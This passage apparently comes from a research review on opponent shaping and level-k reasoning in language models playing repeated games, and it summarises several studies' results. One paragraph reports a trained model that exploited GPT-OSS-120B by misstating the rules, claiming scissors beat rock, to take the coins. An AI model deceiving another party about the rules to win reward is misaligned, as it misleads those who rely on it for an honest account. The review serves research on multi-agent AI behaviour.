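| Advantage Alignment model, greedy model | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment model, model trained on the total | 44.9, 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment models gave up some of the gains from cooperation and in return lost very little to greedy players. They also took somewhat more than half from partners who cooperated unconditionally.

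A harder test was to train a new model specifically to beat a frozen one. The new model learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by misstating the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model went along with this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Against the frozen Advantage Alignment models, the new model learned to cooperate instead, because their tit-for-tat-like play made cooperation its best response.

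This difference shouldn't be credited to deeper opponent modeling. The Advantage Alignment models had trained extensively on this game, while GPT-OSS-120B hadn't and was using little of its reasoning ability. The Advantage Alignment models also don't follow any explicit procedure during play for predicting how their opponents learn. As with the frozen LOQA agents, the test doesn't show whether the model would have resisted a shaper during training.

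The training isn't fully reliable either. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed output. When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept the stored opponents, every run became greedy, so training against varied past versions of the agent wasn't enough to prevent greedy play.

### How deeply language models reason

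Most research on depth in language models has studied the ladder of choices, where each level predicts the choices made at the level below. In an early example, *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 build its predictions one level at a time. To play at level 3, the system first prompts separate copies of the model to predict what each opponent would do at level 2, which requires level-1 predictions. It then gives the level-2 predictions to the player. One player faced four opponents in ten rounds of a guessing game where the target was 0.8 times the average guess.

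In the guessing game, a three-level player won 60% of rounds against two-level opponents, and a two-level player won 52%. Against opponents that answered directly, the three-level player won 77% and the two-level player 82%. In an auction game where players bid for water to survive a drought, the third level raised average survival against two-level opponents from 6.8 rounds to 8.3 and made no difference against direct ones. This is the Holmes and Moriarty pattern again, in which it is best to be exactly one step ahead. However, the guessing-game differences are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from about 100 rounds.

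In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated how many steps six models took without such help. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played 15 simple games in pairs, for 30 rounds each. They averaged between about 0.4 and 1.2 steps, below the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest for people. Giving the models a record of earlier rounds raised the estimates for all six. Letting them discuss the game with another copy of the same model, acting as an adviser, lowered the estimates for all but one.

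An agent that plays better with memory isn't necessarily reasoning more deeply. It can copy what worked in past rounds or respond to what its opponent usually does, and the statistical model may classify the improvement as deeper reasoning. The same problem arose with human players in Nagel's guessing games.

The models in those two studies are now old, and newer ones can follow much longer chains of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at up to ten levels. They designed games in which almost every level leads to a different choice. In one game, players request between 50 and 70 points and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, and so on down to 50 at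 level 10.

When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally chose correctly, even at high levels. When they had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves, accuracy fell sharply, though by different amounts in different games. The models erred by reasoning for the wrong number of steps, not by miscalculating the best response. In such games, these models therefore now have more trouble judging how deeply to reason than reasoning to that depth.

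*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no evidence that models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters changed their reasoning depth in response to other players, although depth varied with model size.

### Opponents that model the model's learning

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) comes closest to a test on the ladder of learning. Language models played hide-and-seek against programs that use nested Bayesian reasoning. In each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The simplest program learns how often the language model picks each place. The second treats the language model as a simple learner of this kind, and the third treats it as a learner that models simple learners.

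Choosing at random breaks even on average, as in matching pennies, so a large loss means the program has found a pattern in the model's play. Against the third program, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters lost 4.9 points per 50-round match as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The version with 72 billion parameters lost more, 13.0 as seeker and 16.1 as hider. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help the models tested at several effort settings.

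Prompting a model to think about its opponent had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 had to state the opposing program's strategy and predict its next move before choosing, its score as hider rose by 9 points a match, but its gain as seeker could have been due to chance. The same kind of prompt made Qwen2.5-32B play much worse against a simple program that repeats a move after winning and switches after losing.

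Xie and colleagues then tested separately how well GPT-5.4 could estimate what the program expected and how well it could use that information. On recorded games, it picked the better move 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate, and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the program's actual expectation. Its own estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%. Newer models may do better, but this gap resembles the one Zhang and Sarkar found with opponents that, unlike these, didn't learn.

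Training on recorded games taught Qwen2.5-7B to handle one kind of opponent but did not make it generally hard to predict. Before training, it lost 13.5 points a match to the third program as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training, it gained 2.3 against that program as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't trained against, it gained 1.9 as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

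Even here, the programs exploit how the model adapts but do not plan ahead to change what it learns, much like the treasure-hunt program that played against people. Methods that give language models an explicit opponent model can have a similar gap. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a model imitate its negotiating partner from past sessions, but the model reproduces the partner's average behavior and treats the partner as unchanging.

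### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how deeply a language model reasons and then measures how much a shaper can change its behavior. The shaping experiments used targets that didn't reason about the shaper, and the experiments on reasoning didn't include a shaper.

The two could be combined fairly directly. Researchers could take the setup from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* and use three copies of the same learner. One would get no help, another would get a forecast of the shaper's next move, and the third would get a forecast of how the shaper would respond over several games if the learner refused to cooperate. They would train a new shaper against each copy, preferably with more than one search method, since the two versions of M-FOS gave such different impressions of LOLA. They would also need to record how much each copy earned with honest partners, so that a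 model that just learned to defect wouldn't count as a success.

As with the study proposed for people, the experiment would need some shapers that respond to refusal and some that don't.

Unlike earlier agents, language models reason separately from their weight updates. A model might correctly conclude in its written reasoning that it should refuse an unfair deal. But if refusing lowers its payoff in that game, training that rewards only each game's payoff will make refusal less likely. The model could then identify exactly what the shaper was doing and still learn to give in, unless the training also rewarded it for what refusal gained later.
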